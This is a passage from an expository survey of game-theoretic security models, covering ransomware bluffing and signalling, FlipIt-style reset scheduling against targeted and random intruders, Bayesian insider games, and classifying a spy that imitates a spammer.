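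| The attacker has no data | V − L | 10 |
| The attacker has it with probability α | V + αT − L | 16 |

The attacker can send a signal, such as a list of the stolen files or a few samples. The signal costs kD if the attacker has the data and more, kN, if not. Meurs and colleagues also point out that two types who send the same signal cannot demand different ransoms in equilibrium, because the demand would reveal which one is bluffing. The ransomware game of Fang and colleagues leaves out this step.

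When V is greater than L, three kinds of equilibrium are possible:

| Equilibrium | Condition | With the values above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separating: only attackers with data send the signal | kD < T < kN | kD < 10 < kN |
| Pooling: both types send it | kN < αT | kN < 6 |
| Pooling: neither type sends it | kD > (1 − α)T | kD > 4 |

A signal that victims fully believe raises the ransom by T, from 10 to 20. The types separate if that increase is worth the cost of signaling for an attacker who stole data but not for a bluffer who has none. If both types signal, victims learn nothing from it, but an attacker who stays silent can get only 10 instead of 16. Meurs and colleagues use the D1 criterion to justify this lower ransom. Silence saves the bluffer more, so victims assume a silent attacker has no data. If neither type signals, a thief who did so could raise the ransom from 16 to 20, which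 is not worthwhile when the signal costs more than 4.

More than one of these equilibria can exist at once, and sometimes none does. For example, if kD is 1 and kN is 8, bluffers want to imitate thieves and thieves want to be distinguishable from bluffers, so no pattern is stable unless the attackers randomise.

The values in the tables come from the study's calibration. Meurs and colleagues judged that both signals cost little compared with the other amounts. They concluded that the most likely outcome is pooling with signals, in which attackers offer evidence whether or not they have the data, and victims pay a ransom that reflects their doubt.

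The calibration is rough, because Meurs and colleagues chose α = 0.6 as a compromise and set T equal to L by judgement, though the data did suggest that V exceeds L by around €300,000 on average. The evidence on signalling costs is also mixed. In four of six negotiations that the study describes, the attackers only claimed in the ransom note to have stolen data. The victims did not believe them, and no data appeared afterwards on the attackers' leak sites. Two of these victims paid anyway because they needed their files. In the other two negotiations the attackers sent lists of files, and both victims believed them. This looks more like separation, with bluffers making unsupported claims and thieves sending proof. But Meurs and colleagues note that an intruder can list files fairly easily without copying them, so bluffers could learn to send lists too.

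Making bluffing more expensive, for example with better monitoring of outgoing data, can help the attackers. In one of the study's examples, raising the cost of bluffing (kN) from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the criminals' expected payoff from 3.95 to 4.95. Bluffers stop spending money on fake proof, and those who did steal data can demand more because victims now believe them.

### When the attacker does not know what the data is worth

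Proof of what was stolen can also make the victim less likely to pay. In one of the six cases, the victim read the list of stolen files, decided they were unimportant, and refused to pay. The attackers then published the data.

Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright add this second kind of secret to the game in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*. Only the victim knows whether it has sensitive data. The attacker can demand a large sum that only victims with sensitive data will pay, or a smaller sum that all victims will pay.

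In the first example, publication would do damage of 4 to victims with sensitive data and 2 to the rest, V is 3 and L is 1. An attacker who proves the theft can get 6 from victims with sensitive data and 4 from the others. If two-thirds of victims have sensitive data, demanding 6 and demanding 4 bring in the same amount on average. Including attacks in which the theft fails, the attacker expects to gain 2.95. An attacker who knew the value of each victim's data would expect 3.62, so not knowing it reduces the expected gain by about 18%. In two more examples, the loss reaches 23% when both types of attacker send signals and 20% when neither does.

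These are the largest losses in each example. The loss falls to zero when all victims are alike, because the attacker then has nothing to guess. Victims do not always benefit from the attacker's uncertainty. Those with sensitive data gain when the attacker makes the smaller demand, but when the attacker makes the larger one, victims are on average no better off than if the attacker had known which of them had sensitive data.

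The hacker's loss from not knowing what the data is worth can be far greater when there are more than two possible values. In the simplified ransomware game, a genuine hacker who knew each victim's file value x could demand just under 0.9x from everyone and collect 0.9 on average. Without that knowledge, the hacker collects 0.33, which is 63% less. This comparison supports Meurs and colleagues' advice that victims keep the value of their data as private as possible.

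### Bargaining with private limits

The games so far allow only one demand, but a negotiation gives the victim more to observe. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, the two sides take turns making offers while the victim's losses from downtime grow. Only the attacker knows the lowest ransom it will accept, and only the victim knows the most it can or will pay. If both sides knew both limits, the attacker would open with a sum the victim preferred to further haggling, and the victim would accept it at once. Because the limits are private, the talks can go on longer and add to the victim's losses.

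The attacker's replies reveal something about the lowest ransom they would accept. *Ransomware Negotiation* proposes that a victim facing a high opening demand choose at random between a low counteroffer and the most they would pay, making the low offer at least half the time. A rational attacker rejects the low offer only if their minimum is above it. But the model has no fake hackers. Attackers with a reputation to protect return the files once paid, and victims refuse to pay attackers without one, as in Li and Liao's model of a single attack.

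If some hackers are fake, a victim has reason to suspect one who readily accepts a low ransom. When the victim's loss is fixed and both sides' limits are known, the model predicts a ransom halfway between the most the victim would pay and the least the hacker would accept. Suppose the victim would pay at most 10. A genuine hacker who would accept no less than 2 would settle for 6, while a fake hacker who would accept almost nothing would settle for about 5. To pass as genuine, the fake hacker has to hold out for 6, which is easy to do. If the machine is still infected, each day of delay also earns the fake hacker more income. A victim could offer 1, which only a fake hacker would want to accept, but a fake hacker who expected this test would refuse.

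The same paper proposes an encrypted protocol to shorten negotiations. The victim enters the most they would pay, the attacker enters the least they would accept, and a joint computation produces a ransom without revealing either figure. When the victim's limit is at least as high as the attacker's, the average ransom is half the victim's limit. Under the model's assumptions, both sides do best to enter their true limits. But the protocol cannot make the attacker hand over a working key, so a fake hacker would willingly take part.

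### Evidence that a fake hacker would find hard to copy

The reasoning about stolen data also applies to the genuine and fake types. In the simplified game, a hacker whom victims trust completely would demand 1. Being trusted rather than judged fake is then worth 0.37 to a genuine hacker and 0.55 to a fake one. Evidence can separate them only if it costs the genuine hacker less than 0.37 and the fake hacker more than 0.55. Evidence that costs both the same will fail, because the fake hacker can afford to pay more for it.

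Test decryption doesn't reveal the hacker's type, because any hacker with a working key can decrypt a few sample files with almost no effort. It can also fail to show whether the hacker is able to restore all the files. Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, explain that attackers encrypt in a hurry to avoid notice, which can damage some files beyond recovery. Victims seldom find out until after they have paid. If one file in ten is damaged, three samples chosen at random will all decrypt properly 73% of the time.

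Reliable decryption software is expensive. In the model of Ryan and colleagues, decryption works with probability I/(I + I50), where I is the attacker's investment and I50 is the investment needed for 50% reliability. Reaching 90% takes nine times I50. A fake hacker has no reason to spend that money, but the victim cannot see who has spent it. In practice, the evidence is the strain's record in earlier cases, which professional negotiators can use to estimate its reliability.

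A hacker could also offer to give up control of the machine before the victim pays. A genuine hacker would lose nothing by this, since that type earns only the ransom, whereas a fake hacker would lose Δ from each payer. But the offer would not separate the types in the example, because a fake hacker who left early and demanded 1 would still earn 1.37, compared with 1 for a hacker whom nobody trusts. The offer shows that the hacker is leaving, but it doesn't show whether the key will arrive, which is what the victim needs to know.

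A record of returning files can make the hacker's type matter less to the victim, even when it does not reveal that type. Suppose a hacker of the fake type begins by returning files, and paying victims then clean their machines early. Each attack earns the hacker 1.37. Keeping the files instead would earn 1.55, a gain of 0.18, but every later attack on victims who had heard about it would earn 0.37 less. One such attack cancels the gain from two betrayals. So a hacker who plans to continue under the same name, and whose victims talk to each other or hire the same negotiators, has good reason to act like a genuine one.

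A record can mislead because it belongs to a group's name, not to the person using it. A hacker who is about to retire or rename the group has little to lose by cheating, and a customer of a ransomware service can exploit a reputation that others built. Groups also manage what the public sees. Law enforcement officers told Meurs and colleagues that some attackers publish only the data of large organisations to look like a group that attacks prominent victims.

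Paying in instalments lets a victim test the hacker without relying on a record. In one of the six cases, the attackers themselves suggested paying in two stages, though they did not promise to return any files in between. Suppose a hacker agrees to unlock a third of the files after each third of the ransom. A fake hacker who takes the first payment and disappears gets r/3 instead of r. The victim should then start paying if

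x > r + (1 − p)r/(3p).

At p = 0.5 this threshold is 1.33r, compared with 2r for a single payment. A fake hacker could earn more trust by unlocking the first third, but would give back part of what the victim was paying for. Instalments work only if the files can be unlocked in parts. A genuine hacker may also refuse them, because a victim who has recovered the most important files can stop paying too.

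## How often to reset a machine that different intruders may hold

Unlike ransomware attackers, miners, password thieves and spies send no demand, so the owner of a machine may not know whether anyone controls it, let alone which type of intruder. The owner can still defend the machine by resetting it at intervals, either by reinstalling its software or by changing its passwords and keys. A reset ends any intruder's control, but the owner usually doesn't learn whether there was anyone to remove. Each reset also takes time and effort, so the owner has to decide how often to do it.

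### FlipIt

The standard model of this contest is *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013). A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but a player who already holds it wastes the money. Neither player can see the other's moves, and each finds out who held the resource only by making a move. A player's payoff is the share of time they hold the resource, minus their spending on moves per unit of time.

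In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves every 10 days and the attacker every 20. Half of the defender's intervals then contain an attack. The attack is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the attacker holds the resource for half of that interval on average, and for a quarter of the time overall. If the defender makes d moves per unit of time and the attacker makes a, the attacker holds the resource for a/(2d) of the time when the defender is faster. When the attacker is faster, the defender holds it for d/(2a) of the time.

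The equilibrium follows from these shares. Let kD and kA be the costs of a move for the defender and the attacker, and suppose kD is lower. The attacker's payoff is

a/(2d) − kA·a = a[1/(2d) − kA].

The attacker gains by attacking more often if the bracket is positive and does best to stop if it is negative. Both players can stay active only if it is zero, so d = 1/(2kA). The defender's payoff, 1 − a/(2d) − kD·d, is highest when a = 2kD·d², which gives a = kD/(2kA²). With kD = 1 and kA = 1.5, the defender moves once every 3 units of time and the attacker once every 4.5. The attacker holds the resource a third of the time, but its payoff is zero after subtracting kA for each attack. If kA is less than kD, the two players swap roles.

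The defender's reset rate here depends on kA, the attacker's cost per move. If the defender resets the machine faster than 1/(2kA), an attacker who can't see the resets does best to drop out. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to lower the cost of resets, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

So far, control has been worth 1 per unit of time to both players. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) lets this value differ between them. If control is worth u to the attacker, the defender's reset rate becomes u/(2kA), provided that the defender still has the lower cost relative to what control is worth to each player. The best rate therefore depends on the attacker's type, and an intruder who gains twice as much from a machine calls for twice as many resets.

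If a defender resets a machine at regular intervals, an attacker who learns the interval and the time of the last reset can strike straight after each reset and hold the machine almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last reset then does not help predict the next. The attacker then does best to move at regular intervals and ignore what they have learned. In numerical experiments, the defender did better still by adding a fixed wait before each random interval.

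### Targeted and non-targeted attackers

*Mitigating Covert Compromises*, by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, models two kinds of intruder that attack the same machine. A targeted attacker, such as an industrial spy, picks one victim and adapts to its defence. Each attack costs the spy CA, and control earns BA per unit of time. Non-targeted attackers hit machines at random in large numbers, for instance to send spam from them. They don't plan around any single victim's schedule, so the model treats their successful attacks as random arrivals at a fixed rate λ. Together, the non-targeted attackers earn BN per unit of time. Both kinds of intruder can hold the machine at once, and the defender then loses BA + BN per unit of time.

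Apart from the number of attackers, the model differs from FlipIt in two ways. The attackers notice every reset, as a spy reading someone's email would notice when the stolen password stopped working. A targeted attack also takes a random time to succeed, and a reset before then stops it. Once inside, both kinds of attacker earn at a steady rate, like the miner.

Suppose the targeted attacker starts again right after each reset, and let F(t) be the probability that the attack has succeeded after time t. A defender who pays CD for a reset every l units of time has an average loss of

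[CD + BA ∫₀ˡ F(t) dt + BN ∫₀ˡ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt] / l.

The integrals are the expected times for which each kind of attacker holds the machine between two resets. Setting the derivative with respect to l to zero gives the equation for the best period:

CD = BA[lF(l) − ∫₀ˡ F(t) dt] + BN[(1 − e^(−λl))/λ − le^(−λl)].

Under this equation, the defender should reset when the expected daily loss reaches the average loss per day, including the cost of resets. The expected daily loss rises after a reset because an intruder is more likely to be in control as time passes, so waiting longer would raise the average.

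The right-hand side of the equation increases with l, so there is at most one solution. The upper limit of that side is BA times the mean attack time, plus BN/λ. If a reset costs at least that much, the defender should never reset, because the clean time it gains is worth less than the cost.

For example, measure time in months and money in thousands of dollars. Let BN = 1, let random attacks arrive once a month on average, and let a reset cost 0.2. With no targeted attacker, the equation becomes

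0.2 = 1 − e^(−l)(1 + l),

and the best period is about 0.82 months, or 25 days. The defender loses 0.56 a month, compared with 1 if it never resets.

Adding a targeted attacker with BA = 2, whose attacks take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one month, triples the right-hand side and shortens the best reset period to about 0.42 months, or 13 days. The loss is then 1.03 a month, compared with 1.20 if the defender kept to the old schedule.

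### When the targeted attacker responds

The calculation assumed that the targeted attacker always attacks, but this attacker also has a choice. Against resets at a fixed period δ, an attack started right after a reset earns an average of

A(δ) = BA ∫₀^δ F(t) dt

before the next reset. Waiting before attacking only shortens the time in control. The attacker should therefore attack immediately if A(δ) exceeds the cost CA, and not at all if it is lower.

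Let δ be the defender's best period when the targeted attacker always attacks, and δ′ the longer period that is best against the random attackers alone. Theorem 1 of Laszka and colleagues divides the game into four cases:

| Case | Condition | Outcome | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No period δ makes resets worthwhile | The defender never resets, and the targeted attacker attacks once | CD of 3 or more |
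| 2(a) | δ exists and CA ≤ A(δ) | Resets every δ, each followed by an attack | CA up to 0.15; resets every 0.42 months |
| 2(b)i | CA > A(δ), δ′ exists and CA ≥ A(δ′) | Resets every δ′ and no targeted attacks | CA of 0.53 or more; resets every 0.82 months |
| 2(b)ii | CA > A(δ), but δ′ does not exist or CA < A(δ′) | No equilibrium | CA between 0.15 and 0.53 |

In case 1, resetting the machine is not worthwhile even when the defender faces both kinds of attacker, so it is not worthwhile against only one. The targeted attacker attacks once and then keeps the machine for good.

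In case 2(a), the attacker gains from attacking even though the defender resets at the shorter period. No other equilibrium is possible, because if the attacker stayed away, the defender would switch to a longer period or stop resetting, and the attacker would then gain even more from attacking.

In case 2(b), the attacker can't attack constantly in equilibrium, because the defender would then reset every δ, and attacking loses money at that period. The remaining possibility is that the attacker stays away and the defender resets every δ′, which is longer than δ. This is stable only if attacking is still unprofitable at δ′.

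If the resets that suit random attackers alone are too infrequent to deter the targeted attacker, each side keeps changing its strategy in response to the other. Suppose an attack costs 0.3 in the example. A defender who expects targeted attacks resets every 0.42 months. An attack then earns only 0.15, so the attacker gives up. The defender then resets only every 0.82 months, which raises the earnings from an attack to 0.53, and the attacker returns. The same happens if the random attackers do too little damage to justify any resets, because the defender would stop resetting once the targeted attacker gave up.

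The proof considers only a targeted attacker who always attacks or never does. But Laszka and colleagues' lemma lets an attacker who exactly breaks even decide again after each reset, which makes an equilibrium possible. With CA = 0.3, an attack breaks even at a reset period of 0.60 months. That period is also the defender's best choice if the attacker strikes after about 31% of resets, chosen at random, and the defender's average loss is then 0.74. A similar equilibrium exists throughout case 2(b)ii, so "no equilibrium" there means no equilibrium without randomising.

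### Announcing the schedule

A defender that announces its reset schedule and keeps to it can do better. If an attack costs 0.3, the defender can announce resets slightly more often than once every 0.60 months. This makes attacking unprofitable, and the defender loses 0.58 a month, all of it from resets and random attackers.

Announcing the reset schedule also helps when attacks are cheaper. At an attack cost (CA) of 0.1, both sides are active in equilibrium and the defender loses 1.03. Announcing a reset every 0.33 months deters the attacker and cuts the loss to 0.75. If an attack costs less than about 0.04, deterrence takes so many resets that it isn't worth the money.

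Laszka and colleagues prove that a defender who announces a regular schedule needs to compare only four options: δ, δ′, the longest period that deters the targeted attacker, and never resetting. The attacker has to believe the announcement. Once the attacker has left, the defender could reset only every 0.82 months, but in the example with CA = 0.3 this would save only 0.02 a month.

In their numerical results, BN is 0.1 and every other parameter is 1 unless they vary it. The outcome depends on the reset cost as follows:

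| Reset cost | Without an announcement | With an announced schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | No equilibrium | Deters the targeted attacker |
| 0.6 to 1.09 | Both sides active | Deters the targeted attacker |
| 1.09 to 1.93 | The defender gives up | Deters the targeted attacker |
| Above 1.93 | The defender gives up | The defender gives up |

At a reset cost of 1, their equations give a period of 4.0 and a loss of 1.08 without an announcement, and a period of 1.84 and a loss of 0.60 with one.

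They also vary BA. Up to a BA of 0.9, the machine isn't worth protecting, so the attacker takes it once and keeps all of BA. At a BA of 1, the defender resets the machine, and the attacker's payoff drops to about 0.51. An intruder with more to gain can therefore end up with less, if the victim loses as much as the intruder gains and knows it.

### Regular or random resets

Laszka and colleagues find that regular resets are best, while van Dijk and colleagues recommend unpredictable ones against an attacker who adapts. The two results depend on different assumptions about what the attacker sees.

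In FlipIt, an attacker can't see a reset when it happens, so a random schedule makes it harder to know when to strike again. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, the attacker notices the loss of access at once and starts over, without having to guess. The defender is protected instead by the time the next attack takes.

Irregular intervals then help the intruder, because a long interval adds more time in control than a short one removes. Suppose an attack takes a month on average, as before. With a reset every 0.5 months, the intruder holds the machine 21% of the time. If the intervals alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 months, the number of resets is the same but the intruder's share rises to 27%.

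The right reset schedule depends on the type of intruder. An intruder who uses a stolen password every day will notice immediately when it changes, but one who installed a backdoor and plans to return next year may not. Unpredictable resets make more sense against the second type.

### Several attackers at once, or one of unknown type

The defender in this model knows that the spy and the spammers both exist and what each earns. It is unsure only whether either is inside the machine at a given moment, so they are not types in Harsanyi's sense. The defender would have incomplete information if it didn't know whether a spy was interested in it.

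Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, suggest that giving each kind of attack a probability of applying to a particular victim would be an easy extension. They don't carry it out, but the defender's side is simple. Because the average loss is proportional to BA and BN, a defender who can't learn anything between resets only has to multiply each by the probability of the corresponding kind of attack.

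If the targeted attacker in the example exists with probability one half, BA counts as 1 instead of 2, and the best period is about 0.53 months, or 16 days. If the machine instead attracts either the spy or the spammers, with equal probability and never both, BA still counts as 1 but BN counts as one half, which changes the best period.

| Who threatens the machine | Weighted BN | Weighted BA | Best period (months) | Expected loss per month |
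| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random attackers only | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Either random attackers or a targeted one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Random attackers, and perhaps a targeted one | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Both for certain | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.03 |

These figures assume that a targeted attacker, if there is one, always attacks.

The second and third rows also differ in what the defender can learn from a discovery. If only one kind of attacker can be present, a defender who finds spam software on the machine can rule out the spy. But if the two act independently, the defender learns nothing about the spy from finding spam software, and would be mistaken to relax after removing it.

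Knowing whether the targeted attacker exists would reduce the defender's average loss by only 0.03 a month. A defender who knew would lose 1.03 half the time and 0.56 the other half, or 0.79 on average, compared with 0.82 for one who resets every 16 days regardless. The difference is small because a somewhat wrong reset period raises the loss only slightly. Knowing the type mattered more in the wiping game, where the firm had to choose between two extremes.

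The defender's doubt about being a target also affects the attacker. When the defender resets the machine every 0.53 months, an attack earns 0.24, so a targeted attacker whose cost is 0.2 attacks after every reset. If the defender were certain of being a target, the same attacker would attack only some of the time.

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) extends the model of hidden attacks and visible resets to several machines, where a defender with limited resources can't reset every machine on its ideal schedule. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains software defenders against a population of FlipIt attackers that differ in strategy rather than type.

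### Insiders of unknown type

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) presents an explicitly Bayesian FlipIt game in which the unknown type belongs to a third player, an insider with legitimate access to the resource. The defender and an outside attacker move at regular intervals, as in FlipIt, and the defender holds the resource for a share x of the time. The insider leaks or steals a fraction g of whatever the defender holds, up to a maximum G, so the defender keeps x(1 − g).

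| Insider | Motive | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Steals for their own benefit | (x − c)g |
| Inadvertent | Leaks by accident, for example by falling for a phishing email | 0 |
| Corrupt | Sells access to the attacker | (w − c)g |

Here c is the insider's cost per unit leaked and w is the attacker's payment, which exceeds c. The insider is malicious with probability θ1, corrupt with probability θ2, and otherwise inadvertent.

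Jiao and colleagues average the insider's payoff over the three types, which gives

g[θ1(x − c) + θ2(w − c)].

The best g is therefore either 0 or G. The insider leaks G if x is above the threshold c − (θ2/θ1)(w − c), and nothing if x is below it. For a given g, the defender and attacker play as follows, where CD and CA are their costs per move and σ = CA/CD:

| | If σ(1 − g) ≤ 1 | If σ(1 − g) > 1 |
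| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster player | Attacker (or a tie) | Defender |
| Defender's rate | CA(1 − g)²/(2CD²) | 1/(2CA) |
| Attacker's rate | (1 − g)/(2CD) | CD/[2(1 − g)CA²] |
| Share x | σ(1 − g)/2 | 1 − 1/[2σ(1 − g)] |
| Defender's payoff | 0 | 1 − g − 1/σ |

An equilibrium needs g = 0 with x below the threshold, or g = G with x above it.

The conditions printed in the paper differ from these in two places. Jiao and colleagues define the ratio of probabilities as θ1/θ2, but their payoffs lead to θ2/θ1. The term containing this ratio also has the wrong sign when the defender is the faster player, so the printed condition implies that a larger payment to a corrupt insider makes leaking less likely.

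One finding doesn't depend on this ratio. Against an insider known to be malicious, lowering the defender's reset cost can leave the defender worse off. For example, with c = 0.75 and G = 0.5, when σ is just below 2, the insider finds too little to steal and the defender earns almost 0.5. If the defender's cost then falls by slightly more than half, σ rises above 4. The defender holds the resource for longer, stealing becomes worthwhile, and the defender's payoff drops to about 0.25.

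### Does the insider's strategy depend on the type?

In BG-FlipIn, all three insider types share a single g, chosen to maximise an average of their payoffs, whereas a standard Bayesian game would allow a different g for each type. The insider therefore acts without knowing their own motives, and a corrupt insider, who always gains by leaking, may leak nothing because a malicious one would lose by it.

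The types of the three players are also perfectly linked, because each player's type corresponds to the kind of insider in the game. Jiao and colleagues state that players know their own types, so the defender would know the insider's type too and have nothing to be uncertain about. The solution avoids this problem only by averaging over types as if no player knew any of them.

In a standard version, the insider would know their own type and the other two players would know only the probability of each type. A corrupt insider always leaks G, a malicious one leaks G if x exceeds c, and an inadvertent one leaks whatever their carelessness causes. The defender's payoff depends only on the average leak, so the table of rates still applies with that average in place of g.

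Jiao and colleagues prove that the probability of an inadvertent insider doesn't affect the equilibrium, as long as the ratio of the other two types stays the same. In the standard version, it generally does, because inadvertent insiders change the average leak.

The paper's tests are hard to interpret. In the first, Jiao and colleagues ran 100 simulations with insiders of random types, and the defender always earned more with their Bayesian strategy than with strategies designed for a known malicious, inadvertent or corrupt insider. But each comparison changed the attacker's strategy along with the defender's. With their values (CD = 0.2, CA = 1, c = 0.51, w = 1.02 and G = 0.75), the defender's rate is 0.5 under all four strategies. The attacker's rate is 0.1 under the Bayesian strategy and 0.4 under those for malicious and corrupt insiders, so the defender earned more only because the attacker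 moved less often.

The low attack rate also depends on the sign error. With these values and equal probabilities for malicious and corrupt insiders, the corrected threshold is zero, so the insider leaks the maximum and the attacker's equilibrium rate is 0.4.

In a second set of simulations, where each reset carried a larger penalty, the Bayesian strategy sometimes did worse than the strategy for inadvertent insiders. Over 100 runs, however, the Bayesian strategy earned a total of 2.16, compared with −0.78 for the other.

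Jiao and colleagues also tested the strategies on rented cloud servers that processed sensor readings, with an insider whose type kept changing. Over 36 runs, the Bayesian strategy earned a total of 8.70 and the alternative earned 5.28 when the alternative matched the insider's real type in a quarter of the runs. When it matched the real type every time, the totals were 8.26 and 5.80. Knowing the type can't hurt a defender if the attacker behaves the same way, so the second gap must come from the attacker's behaviour. The defender's rate was again 0.5 throughout, and the attacker's was again 0.1 under the Bayesian strategy.

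In the standard version, with these costs, equally likely types and an average accidental leak of 0.375, the attacker's rate would be about 0.27 and the defender's would still be 0.5. When the defender is the faster player, its rate depends only on the attacker's cost, so doubt about the insider changes how much the defender expects to earn but not how often it should reset.

In an earlier paper, *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, Chen, Chen and Hong model only two kinds of insider, malicious and inadvertent. The malicious kind leaves the defender worse off, but the defender should be more active against the inadvertent kind. They recommend a relatively high level of monitoring and defence for a defender who doesn't know which kind it has.

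### When the contest sets the prior

Most Bayesian games take the prior as given, but Pawlick and colleagues derive it from a FlipIt game. Their example is a self-driving car that receives steering commands from a cloud service. An attacker may secretly control the service, so the service has two types, safe and compromised. The car's prior probability p that the service is compromised equals the share of time the attacker controls it.

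The car compares each command with what its own control system would do, and classes a large difference as high-risk. It then decides whether to obey. This is a signalling game, and its outcome determines what controlling the service is worth to each side. Those values determine how often the defender and the attacker move, and therefore p. Pawlick and colleagues use the term Gestalt equilibrium for a value of p that is consistent with both games.

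When the defender is the faster player, p is half of kD/kA times the ratio of control's value to the attacker to its value to the defender. If kD/kA is 0.4, then p is 0.4 when the car obeys high-risk commands, because control is worth twice as much to the attacker as to the defender. When the car obeys only low-risk commands, control is worth the same to both, and p is 0.2.

A car that ignores high-risk commands whenever p is above 0.1 will then ignore them, and p will be 0.2. But if the car's limit is 0.3, neither obeying nor ignoring them is consistent. Obeying high-risk commands attracts so many attacks that the car should ignore them, and once it does, the service becomes safe enough to obey. As with the targeted attacker, only randomising could produce a consistent outcome. Pawlick and colleagues find an equilibrium in the one case they solve, and leave the general conditions for later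 work.

### How people play FlipIt

All these results assume that both sides calculate well. Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, tested this assumption with 310 people recruited online in the United States. Each played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds against a computer that moved at regular intervals of one to five seconds. The best reply is to move just after the computer does. Six groups received different amounts of information, from none to the computer's exact interval and the time of its first move.

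Players improved over the rounds, though older players improved less. The information players received, their gender, and how much they enjoy demanding thought made a significant difference. Nochenson and Grossklags expect that almost everyone would find the best reply in longer games.

This supports the assumption that attackers can learn a regular schedule, although the players in the experiment had only seconds to do it and little money at stake. It is weaker evidence about defenders, because the players could learn from experience, whereas someone who reinstalls a server usually doesn't find out whether the reset was needed.

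Basak, Cerny and colleagues used a version of FlipIt to study whether individual differences can help a defender predict what different types of attacker will do (*An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, 2018). Their attacker types differ in how they make decisions, not in what they earn. A defender could therefore need different reset schedules for two intruders who earn the same from a machine, if one returns promptly after every reset and the other loses patience.

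## How long to watch an intruder before deciding what it is

Scheduled resets suit a defender who cannot tell whether anyone is inside the machine. A defender who has spotted an intruder can remove them at once or watch them for a while to learn their type. Watching gives the intruder more time in control, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast the damage builds up.

In the wiping game, wiping costs 2 and prevents damage of 10 if the intruder is harmful. If the firm thinks the probability of that is 0.1, it leaves the server alone and expects to lose 1, apart from any damage already done. Suppose the firm can watch for a day first, and harmful intruders upload something that day with probability 0.6 and harmless ones with probability 0.1. The firm then wipes the server only if it sees an upload. If the damage comes at a steady 1 a day, as a miner's might, watching first lowers the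 expected loss to 0.76. If half of the damage comes on the first day, as a password thief's might, the expected loss stays at 1 because the added damage from waiting cancels the benefit of what the firm learns.

But an intruder who suspects that the firm is watching can act like the harmless type for a while.

### A spy who can imitate a spammer

Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio (2012), in *A Network Security Classification Game*, analyse an intruder of this kind. A defender runs a file server and a mail server, and the attacker hits one of them in each period. The attacker is a spy with probability q and otherwise a spammer. A spammer wants the mail server but also explores the network, hitting the file server with a fixed probability θ0. A spy wants the files and chooses the probability θ1 of hitting the file server, otherwise hitting the mail server as camouflage. After N periods, the defender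 has to classify the attacker.

| Event | Cost to the defender |
| --- | --- |
| A spy hits the file server | c1 |
| A spammer hits the mail server during the watch | c0 |
| The defender classifies a spammer as a spy | F |
| The defender classifies a spy as a spammer | c1θ1/(1 − δ) |

The last cost arises because a misclassified spy stays permanently and keeps hitting the file server at the same rate. Each period of delay multiplies the value of income by the discount factor δ, so an endless income of c1θ1 per period is worth c1θ1/(1 − δ). With c1 = 1, δ = 0.99 and θ1 = 0.3, that is 30.

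Let α be the probability that the defender takes a spammer for a spy, β the probability that it takes a spy for a spammer, and W = 1 + δ + … + δ^(N−1) the discounted length of the watch. The defender's expected cost is

q[βδ^N c1θ1/(1 − δ) + c1θ1W] + (1 − q)[αδ^N F + c0(1 − θ0)W].

The spy's cost is negative, because it is an income:

−βδ^N c1θ1/(1 − δ) − c1θ1W.

A higher θ1 increases the spy's gain in each period but reduces β. Watching longer reduces the defender's errors but gives both types more time to do harm.

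### How many hits identify a spy

After N periods with z hits on the file server, the defender can compare how likely each type was to produce that record. The likelihood ratio is

L = (θ1/θ0)^z × [(1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0)]^(N−z).

The defender should decide on "spy" when the expected cost of missing a spy is at least the expected cost of a false alarm, which means when L is at least

K = (1 − q)F(1 − δ)/(qc1θ1).

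The ratio rises with every hit on the file server, so the test reduces to counting. The defender classifies the attacker as a spy if z is at least

m = {ln K + N ln[(1 − θ0)/(1 − θ1)]} / {ln(θ1/θ0) + ln[(1 − θ0)/(1 − θ1)]},

rounded up to a whole number. The defender doesn't know θ1, so it has to use the rate it expects from a spy.

### Why a fixed window is rarely stable

Bao and colleagues solved the game numerically with θ0 = 0.1, c0 = 0.01, c1 = 1 and δ = 0.99. For each rate the defender might expect, they found the defender's best N and m, and then the spy's best rate against those values. In a pure equilibrium, where neither player randomises, the spy's best rate is the one the defender expected.

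In the first setting, one attacker in a hundred is a spy (q = 0.01) and the penalty for a false alarm is F = 10. A defender who expects the spy to hit the file server about as often as a spammer does would need too long to tell the two apart, so it treats every attacker as a spammer. The spy then hits the file server every time and gets a payoff of 100.

The defender starts to watch when it expects a rate of about 0.375. It watches for 17 periods, and by the formula above it needs six hits on the file server to decide on "spy". Six hits give a likelihood ratio of 50 and five give only 9, while K is 26. The spy can respond in several ways:

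| Spy's rate | Chance of passing as a spammer | Spy's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.269 | 70% | 20.2 |
| 0.375 | 34% | 16.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 15.7 |

The spy's best rate is 0.269, well below the rate the defender expected. If the defender expects a higher rate, it watches for less time, and the spy's best rate rises but stays below the expected one. The spy's best rate therefore jumps from far above the expected rate to below it without ever matching it, so no pure equilibrium exists.

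The second setting raises q to 0.1. Because spies are more common, the defender starts watching at a lower expected rate and watches for longer. At first the watch is so long that the spy prefers to hit the file server every time and accept certain detection at the end. The spy switches to camouflage only when the expected rate reaches about 0.431, where the watch is short enough to make camouflage the better choice. The spy's best rate again jumps past the expected rate.

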